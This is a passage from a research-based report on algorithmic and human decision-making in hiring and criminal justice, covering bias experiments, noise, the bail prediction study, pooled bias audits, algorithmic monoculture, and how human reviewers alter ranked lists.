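Other experiments have found larger penalties. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a summary of the worldwide evidence, reports that ethnic minority candidates get 29% fewer positive replies than majority candidates, older candidates 34% fewer than younger ones, and candidates with a disability 41% fewer than those without. Some of the disability gap may reflect real limits on what candidates could do in the job. The penalties have hardly changed in decades, despite anti-discrimination laws and company diversity programmes. In the American experiment, the racial gap was only 9% of the contact rate for Black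 names, perhaps because very large employers are less biased.

These experiments test employers rather than unaided people, since some of the 108 companies probably used screening software. Kline and colleagues think algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms, because the gaps varied little with the company that supplied the hiring website. They found much smaller racial gaps at firms where the replies came from the same few phone numbers. This supports centralizing hiring decisions, though a well-run personnel office might reduce the gaps as much as a machine would.

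People also disagree when prejudice plays no part. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this noise, which they define as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a check at an insurance company found that two underwriters pricing the same policy typically differed by 55%, and two claims adjusters valuing the same claim by 43%. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

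Some noise comes from one judge being stricter than another overall. The book argues that more of it comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases, as when one recruiter forgives a career gap and another forgives a typing error. The same person's judgments also vary from day to day. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a study of Louisiana judges whose sentences rose by about 6% after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. In another study, immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule for an applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outside.

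In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Relihan reports that Kahneman told the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that noise limits accuracy. A standard result in statistics gives the limit. Suppose two recruiters score the same applicants, their scores correlate at 0.5, and all their disagreement is due to chance. Neither recruiter's scores can then correlate with the applicants' real ability at more than the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, however unprejudiced and experienced the recruiters are.

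### The bail study

The best-known attempt to estimate what a machine could add is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). Kleinberg and Mullainathan worked on both this study and the proof that fairness conditions conflict. The paper examines bail in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, so the decision depended on a prediction. Using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, the researchers trained a model on the current charge and past record, left out race, and tested it on cases it had not seen.

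Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have known the risk and accepted it because they thought jail was worse, so this alone does not prove that they misjudged anyone.

The researchers couldn't observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They got round part of this problem by comparing judges. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If judges rank risk as the model does, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. The additional people jailed by the second most lenient fifth of judges could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The comparison covers only the effect of jailing more people, so the researchers could use the known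 behaviour of defendants whom the lenient judges released.

For the headline estimates, the researchers made a bolder assumption. They simulated a rule that jails people strictly in order of predicted risk. Such a rule would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, missed court dates fell by about 25% with the same share of defendants released. Alternatively, the rule could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. A version of the rule also reduced the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

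Judges see things that are not in the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 60 who came to court with their families and jails the 40 who came alone. If 15% of the 60 miss their court date, the simulation applies the same rate to the 40 and predicts that 6 would miss theirs. If their true rate is 30%, 12 would. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the gains remained under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information.

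They also checked whether hidden information helps judges in practice. They built a second model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts, then released defendants in order, starting with those judges would be most likely to release. This model outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, made their decisions worse on the whole. This result is more awkward for defenders of human discretion than the headline figures are.

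The study compares a machine with an unaided judge. According to a footnote, the figures are not a proposal to let algorithms decide, because judges would use the predictions as advice and might not follow them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that it is a separate question whether judges' departures from the advice would add knowledge or bring back old mistakes.

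Later evidence comparing algorithms with unaided people mostly favours the algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. They found the same result on the original data, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, just as recruiters do not learn whether they were right about the people they reject.

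Bail decisions suit a machine unusually well because the law names one outcome to predict, and the court records whether it happened for each defendant it releases. An employer has only a stand-in for "good employee", and it sees how people perform only if it hires them, which it does for far fewer applicants than it turns away. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) observe in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a bail algorithm discriminates.

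### The same CV, ten times

The promise of consistency depends on a fixed formula, which gives the same answer to the same input every time. Some of the software on sale doesn't work that way. *Humanless Resources?* describes a test that the campaign group Privacy International ran in early 2026 on free trials of two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then answered every advertisement in each set with the same real CV.

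On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a cut-off of 6, two of the ten identical applications would have failed. When the testers switched on such a cut-off in a second round, the software applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

Manatal scored the technologist's own CV more consistently, giving it 28% eight times out of ten. But it gave a ChatGPT-written version of that CV 55% one time and 78% another. Both platforms also rated the ChatGPT versions above the real CVs, even though ChatGPT had left a placeholder in square brackets where the candidate's degree should have been.

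Talenteria (2026) replied that qualified human reviewers sometimes weigh the same CV differently too. The company has moved to a newer model since the test and now lets recruiters replace a score with their own. Manatal did not reply. Privacy International grants that people vary but says they can at least explain their reasoning. The test included no human recruiters, so it cannot show whether they would have been more consistent than the software. The sample was also small, at ten copies of a CV on a free trial. Still, the test does show that an employer cannot assume a score is consistent just because a computer produced it.

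Random variation is also cheaper to reduce in software than in people. An employer could have the system score every CV ten times and take the average, which would shrink the random part of the variation to about a third. Paying ten recruiters to read 1,000 applications each would cost far more. But averaging would not help applicants who wrote their own CVs, because the preference for ChatGPT's prose was a bias and would remain however many times the scoring was repeated.

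The bail model and these products are both called algorithms, but a good result for one is not evidence that the other works. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who expected such disappointments, argue that algorithms in criminal justice have failed mainly because people built and deployed them badly, and that regulation gives builders and buyers little reason to do better.

### What a pooled audit misses

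They remain hopeful because they think a bad algorithm is easier to repair than a bad decision-maker. An employer can write down how many unqualified people it will interview to avoid missing one qualified person. It can test the rule on last year's applicants, see which groups it disadvantages, and change it for everyone next year. Managers who decide separately each make their own trade-off and may not know what it is. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, likewise thinks properly built algorithms could do much to reduce discrimination, though he warns that the data or the target may already contain it.

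This advantage depends on testing for the right thing. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of the vendor pymetrics from 2018 to 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. Employers typically rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

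The vendor tried to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the positions. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%, above the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately and counted it as a failure if it broke the rule and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

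| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions that fail the test for this group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the best-treated group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, uses an imaginary hiring tool to explain how pooling can hide this. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of the white applicants for both. Overall, it recommends 50% of each group, even though Black applicants have a poorer chance in finance. In the real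 data, pooling probably hid the problem more by diluting it than by cancelling it out, since only four positions failed the test for white applicants.

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and in its official worked example the city appears to merge the data this way. A tool can therefore pass its audit and still disadvantage Black applicants in a quarter of the applications they send.

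None of this shows that the software was worse than recruiters would have been. In an experiment with equally strong applications, Kline and colleagues estimated that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, had no measure of who could do the work, or of whether the games predict it, so some of the gaps may have had causes other than discrimination. Most applicants also did not state their race, so their study probably missed some failing positions.

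The study supports the case for automation in one respect, because no one could have carried it out on human recruiters. Pymetrics's models always give the same score for the same gameplay, so the researchers could ask what would have happened if a person had applied for hundreds of other jobs. But the claim that software keeps its trade-offs in one place needs qualifying, since this one vendor had 555 models and each could go wrong in its own way. Outsiders could test the models only because pymetrics agreed to share its records, and the researchers fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

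### Rejected everywhere

Coglianese's standard applies to one decision at a time, but people looking for work usually face several. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, as the employer with 1,000 applicants does. If their mistakes are unrelated, a qualified person who applies to all five has a 1 in 3,125 chance of five rejections. If all five use the same scores and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 5. Now suppose the shared system wrongly rejects only 10%. Every employer makes better decisions than it did alone, and the average qualified applicant gets half as many wrong rejections. But one in ten gets no interview anywhere, compared with 1 in 3,125 when the employers' mistakes were unrelated.

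The pymetrics records show a milder version of this. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applications, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, built from the actual rejection rates of the positions people chose. They found that, however many applications people sent, more of them were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted. Few people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation.

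This happened partly because the vendor kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. In a few cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant who failed at one also failed at the other.

The researchers compared this with the fictitious applicants whom Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 separate companies. Those applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as independent decisions would predict, which suggests that the errors of separate employers are less alike. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally well qualified. Real applicants differ in ability, and even five recruiters working independently would all tend to reject the weakest. Without a measure of ability, nobody can tell how many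 of the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere deserved better.

The software did not shut anyone out of the whole market. When the researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of them. But those 52 are hard to find. The average applicant in the records sent 1.24 applications. When the researchers drew positions at random from those that similar applicants had tried, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

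A vendor could let people replay the games sooner. Employers could also use a wider range of vendors, although models from different companies may share training data or an underlying model and so reject the same people. A single employer has little reason to pay for either remedy, because most of the benefit would go to applicants whom other firms hire.

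## Do human reviewers make ranked decisions fairer?

Recruiters who treat groups equally when working alone may not do so when they see a ranked list, and they may make unequal choices even from a list that passes an audit. To learn whether human review makes decisions fairer, researchers have to compare the system's own choices with those of people who can see and change its list. Few have done this in real recruiting.

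### Recruiters at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs done at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. In each job, one recruiter looks in a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about one vacancy. The system first offers a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter can go through this list and then search the database by hand, or skip the list and only search. Recruiters used the list in 37,070 jobs and skipped it in 21,695. They contacted about 23 people per job.

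The main measure is women's selection rate divided by men's. A ratio of 0.7 means that if 10 in every 1,000 men in the database hear about a vacancy, 7 in every 1,000 women do. To see whom the system would have selected on its own, Kaya and Bogers took the same number of people from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted for that job.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
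|---|---|
| System alone, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| People these recruiters took from the list | 0.791 |
| People these recruiters found afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters chose more evenly than the system, whether or not they used its list. The ratio also rose as they looked more closely. In jobs where they used the list, the ratio was 0.734 among the candidates they saw, 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think more careful attention produces fairer choices.

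They also conclude that recruiter and system do better together than either does alone, because 0.854 is higher than 0.813. The text reports a statistically significant difference of 0.063, but the figures in the paper's table differ by only 0.041. This claim is weaker because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, partly according to the job's industry and how difficult it looked, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The table suggests that they do. The system's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 over all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. This gap of about 0.03 existed before recruiters selected anyone, and it could account for most of the 0.041.

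The comparison within the same jobs does not have this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio improved from 0.710 for the system to 0.854 for the people they contacted.

It is harder to say how the recruiters achieved this. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, ages and sex from them, so they could not count the women on the list. (Kaya and Bogers inferred many candidates' sex from first names.) Recruiters may have guessed candidates' sex from their work histories and tried to compensate. Another possible explanation for the 0.876 is that recruiters had already taken the suitable men from a list with too many men on it, which left fewer men to find in the search that followed. The paper's evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right.

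The ratio also gives little information about who was suitable. Kaya and Bogers call it conditional demographic parity, but for these figures the only condition is that a person's CV was online, so it is close to plain demographic parity. If Jobindex handles many vacancies in trades where few women work, the ratio would fall below 1 even if every recruiter were fair.

Figures for separate occupations partly avoid this problem because they compare people in the same line of work. Women were contacted at 0.59 times the rate of men among electricians, and at 1.39 times the rate of men among candidates for executive posts. Men had the higher rate in about 85% of the 87 categories, including childcare, where the ratio was 0.73 even though women had 64% of the CVs. But the paper gives these figures only for people recruiters contacted, so they do not show whether recruiters improved on the system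 in each occupation.

Jobindex does not find out who gets hired, but it does know who replied with interest. Lists with a more even gender balance did not get fewer of these replies (the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.067). On this evidence, recruiters made the lists more balanced without apparently reducing interested replies, but nobody knows whether more women got jobs.

### Following a biased adviser

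The list at Jobindex was moderately skewed, and recruiters could not see the trait it was skewed on. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, made the trait visible and controlled the skew. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform, so most were members of the public, not professional recruiters. They had usable data from 528 of them.

Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the résumés belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Names and student societies signalled their race, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the four were about equally qualified. The fifth résumé was for a different occupation and was included to test whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected it had to choose two people from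 one group and one from the other.

Everyone did the first round without advice and three more with recommendations from a simulated AI. In one of these the advice was neutral. In another it was moderately biased, either favouring white candidates at the rate real language models did or disfavouring them at the same rate. In the third it was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

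For well-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates was 49% with either no advice or neutral advice. It rose to 75% when the advice was moderately biased in favour of white candidates and 90% when it was severely biased. Moderate and severe bias in the other direction lowered it to 25% and 9%. Participants therefore showed no measurable preference of their own and followed the software's bias in either direction. With moderate bias, the difference between their choices and the software's was not statistically significant.

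A low opinion of the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who rated it as poor were still about 45% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when it severely favoured non-white candidates. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant to their decisions, severe bias changed choices by an average of only 4% when it fitted common stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. These participants may have recognised only the bias that fitted the stereotypes.

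Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Many employers use it in bias training. Taking the test seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. This result can't support the suggestion in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that companies could reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training.

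Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes from the experiment that people cannot adequately identify and offset AI bias. But the participants had little chance to do so. The four candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a weaker one. Each participant also saw only one severely biased list, and two white names recommended on one list could easily be a coincidence. The bias shows up only when someone looks at hundreds of lists together, as the researchers did.

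This narrows the finding, but the effect can still do harm. Real rankings contain many candidates whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point, and a recruiter with four minutes will often let the software break the tie. If the software favours the same group every time, the recruiter can make a defensible choice in each case and still discriminate over the year.

### Professionals who ignored most of the advice

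In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who had money at stake.

The applicants were real, although the jobs and loans were small. Some months earlier, 528 people had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. One used an applicant's sex and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The other, which they called fair, left out sex and nationality.

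Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if a person they had chosen did many sums or repaid generously. About a third had no software, a third had the fair model, and a third had the other model. The researchers told them which they had, and warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

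Without software, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. The other model strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The warning did not prevent this, and professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one.

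They followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the software every time.

A reviewer can reject much of the software's advice and still pick up its bias. Suppose a manager compares 100 pairs of equally good applicants, one man and one woman in each, and would hire 50 men and 50 women without software. If the software changes the manager's mind in only five pairs, always in favour of the man, the manager hires 55 men and 45 women, which makes men 22% more likely to be hired than women.

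The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before the task, they had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those who preferred men chose more men, whichever software they had. Stated preferences influenced choices just as much among people who had no software. The fair model therefore did not make reviewers' prejudices worse, as some researchers had feared, but it did not restrain them either. This is a milder finding than Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences.

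Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance about when to override a recommendation. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from, but their answers give some reason to doubt that a reviewer will stand up for the applicant.

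### A fairer list for a biased employer

If people adopt the bias of a ranked list, they might also adopt a correction to it. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested this with 1,079 online participants who played the part of employers. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The researchers chose three lists of seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half.

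Participants chose four people, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: helping with a house move, staffing an event and doing someone's shopping. Some saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, some in a random order, and others in an order produced by a fair-ranking algorithm, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. This algorithm extends the prefix method of *FA\*IR*. The table shows women's share of the choices.

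| | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| House move, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| House move, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Women made up 30% of each list. The fair order almost tripled their share of first choices for the house move, which matters a lot if only one person gets the job. Over all four choices, the gains in their share were between 2.5 and 5.2 percentage points. For the house move and the shopping, a random order produced more than half of that gain, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

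The effect of the fair order also depended on the candidates. On one list, the women had records similar to the men's but ranked lower, and the fair order raised their share of the four choices for a house move from 11.9% to 21.6%. On another list, where the women had better records than the men, participants already gave them 41.4% of the places under TaskRabbit's order, and the fair order added only about four percentage points.

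To find out how much the employers' own preferences mattered, Sühr and colleagues swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. On the list where the seven majority candidates had far more experience, the three minority candidates got 18.4% of the choices for a house move when they were women and 23.3% when they were men. For the event, they got 22.9% as women and 17.8% as men. The fair ranking, which put them in the same positions every time, could get employers to notice them but couldn't stop employers from thinking of carrying furniture as a man's job.

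This comparison was exploratory, and the participants weren't hiring anyone. All ten candidates fitted on one screen. A recruiter who has to scroll through hundreds of candidates may never see those near the bottom, so order could matter more in practice than it did here.

Some participants applied their own ideas of fairness. In about one in eight of the written explanations sampled, participants said they had tried to balance the sexes. A few had knowingly favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another. Platform operators who reorder a list to help women cannot know whether an employer will add a further correction or cancel theirs.

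### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Concern about people who misuse a fair tool goes back to research on risk scores in criminal justice. Sühr and colleagues cite the best-known early experiment, by Green and Chen (2019), as evidence that an algorithm meant to make decisions more objective can lead to unequal outcomes when biased users are free to accept or reject its advice. The hiring studies extend this concern to rankings and, in the European experiment, to professionals.

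A year later, a study of real decisions had more hopeful results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

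The county later discovered that a fault had been giving the tool wrong data, such as zeros where a family did have a record. Many of the scores shown to screeners were slightly wrong, and some were badly wrong. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 calls and compared them with what the screeners did.

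Screeners did not know about the fault, but their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones they saw. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right, since staff who visited the families found reason to provide services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

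Screeners were not as good at recognizing false alarms. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of the cases that it marked as mandatory by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons the screeners did so well. The screeners had heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the data were correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations because they had only past records, and they wondered whether screeners hired later would do as well.

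*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines racial gaps in investigation rates in the same county. If the county had followed the tool alone from 2016 to 2018, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children reported to it, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The screeners who used the tool investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

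Stapleton and colleagues are right that workers reduced the disparity in the algorithm. Before the county had the tool, screeners investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The algorithm alone would have made this gap much wider, but workers and the algorithm together left it almost unchanged.

It is unclear whether the decisions that produced the smaller gap were also more accurate. In the first version of the analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners. After the county supplied better data, the tool was 2 points less accurate. The outcomes used to measure accuracy also depend partly on the decisions, since a child whom nobody investigates is less likely to be taken into care.

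### Automation bias and selective override

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a recruiter never opens the file of a strong applicant ranked 500th. An error of commission occurs when a person acts on the system's bad advice, as when a recruiter invites the tenth-ranked applicant, whose CV plainly lacks a required licence.

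Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that complicated tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that having to answer to other people reduces it. Much of that research took place in aircraft cockpits and hospitals, where there is a fact to check. When the task is to predict what people will do, as it largely is in hiring, researchers more often find the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after they see it make mistakes.

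Participants in both hiring experiments took on the software's bias, but neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion quite describes their behavior. Those in Wilson and colleagues' study followed the software very closely, but nothing in the résumés contradicted its advice, so this was hardly automation bias in the strict sense. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study took on the bias despite showing plenty of algorithm aversion. An employer who measures only how often its recruiters disagree with the system will therefore not learn whether they are correcting its bias.

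Better software may make human reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe a recruiting experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that some people were "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters.

Selective override is a different failure, in which reviewers do use their judgment but depart from the system more readily for some groups than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to receive risk scores. One reason was that judges overrode a rating of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black. The other was that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. This second cause could widen the gap across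 the state even if every judge treated the defendants in their own court alike.

Overrides can be selective even when each one is correct. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants has a system that shortlists 80% of the qualified people in both groups, missing 60 in group A and 16 in group B. A recruiter reviews the rejected applications and recognises half of the 60 but only a quarter of the 16. These 34 people replace 34 unqualified people on the shortlist. The shortlist now has more qualified people, but it no longer meets equal opportunity, because a qualified member of A has a 90% chance of an interview and a qualified member of B has an 85% chance. This could easily happen if the recruiter knows the schools and employers on A's CVs better. Checking the 34 decisions one at a time would not reveal the gap, since each decision is correct.

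Selective override is a risk to look for, but the screeners in Allegheny County seem to have avoided it. After they began using the tool, they investigated more of the cases it would mark as mandatory, and the increase was similar for Black and white children. They were also no more likely to drop such cases in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

### Does the reviewer know better?

To improve a ranking, a reviewer has to overrule the system where it is wrong and leave it alone where it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people can do this. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision.

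People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a sizeable gain, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only when they are good at the task themselves. Showing an explanation or a confidence level with the AI's answer made no significant difference on average.

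Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using a system of AI agents that finds and summarises new experiments by itself. Their analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. It shows the same pattern, with people using AI doing better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.

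In the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the first collection had divided the work this way, too few to show much. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone this time. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as advice.

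Both analyses measure performance, such as accuracy or speed, but not fairness, so they are only indirectly relevant here. The more accurate a ranking system becomes, the more likely a reviewer's changes are to make the list worse on average, and the harder those changes are to defend unless they also make it fairer. At Jobindex, reviewers' changes did make the list more even. Among the professionals in Italy and Germany, the changes cost money and discrimination remained.

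### When review helped and when it did not

The good and bad results differ most clearly in whether reviewers had evidence from outside the system. Allegheny's screeners had heard the caller and could look up the correct records. Participants in the résumé experiment had only a recommendation to separate four near-identical candidates, so they followed it. A recruiter who sees only a score and the CV it was based on is closer to the position of those participants.

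Letting reviewers go beyond the list also seems to help. At Jobindex, the ratio was 0.791 for people recruiters took from the system's list and 0.876 for people they found by searching. Recruiters judging candidates on the list improved on the system's own choice, but they could not pick women the system had left out of the 100.

Reviewers' preferences matter as much as their knowledge. Participants who gave women a fair share of event work gave them less of the moving work, and German professionals still preferred Germans even with a model that ignored nationality. An employer therefore can't assume that a review process that worked for one kind of job will work for another.

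Reviewers also need a way to spot patterns of bias. In a study of German and Turkish job candidates cited by Wilson and colleagues, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias in them. Someone who sees one list at a time will rarely notice it. Jobindex's recruiters worked with the system for more than two years, and over that time their choices became more even in jobs where they used its list. Kaya and Bogers think the recruiters may have learned the system's weaknesses, but have no direct evidence of this.

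All of these conditions come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The screeners were experienced officials who dealt with children at risk, while the résumé readers were strangers who had four minutes and no stake in the result. Nobody has yet varied what a single group of recruiters can see, how far they can search and how much time they have. None of the hiring studies followed applicants into a real job, so they don't show whether the people whom reviewers added or removed would have done the work well.

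An employer can find out how its own reviewers change a ranking if it keeps the system's original list. Kaya and Bogers could compare 0.710 with 0.854 only because Jobindex had stored both the list and the names of the people recruiters contacted. If the recruiter's changes overwrite the ranking, the employer has only one set of selection rates and cannot tell whether the software or the recruiter produced the gap.

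## Who should choose between competing fairness metrics?

An employer that has measured the gaps between groups still has to decide which of them matter and how large a gap it will accept, and it cannot determine either from its records.

### Why somebody has to choose

The argument for giving humans this choice starts from the conflict between fairness metrics when base rates differ. Any choice between them favours some people over others, and no formula ranks the metrics from best to worst. So somebody has to decide whose interests give way, and the people who lose out should be able to find out who decided and object.

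For the employer with 1,000 applicants, demographic parity would move 72 interviews from group A to group B, while equal opportunity would move none. Applicants have reason to care which metric the employer adopts, even if they have no theory of justice.

The argument is weaker where base rates are nearly equal, and the law may rule out some options. The most doubtful step is the claim that no formula ranks the metrics. Hedden thinks calibration is the only common criterion that is plausibly necessary for fairness. But even if he is right, an employer can draw many shortlists from the same calibrated scores, using one cut-off for everyone or a separate one for each group, and still has to choose among them.

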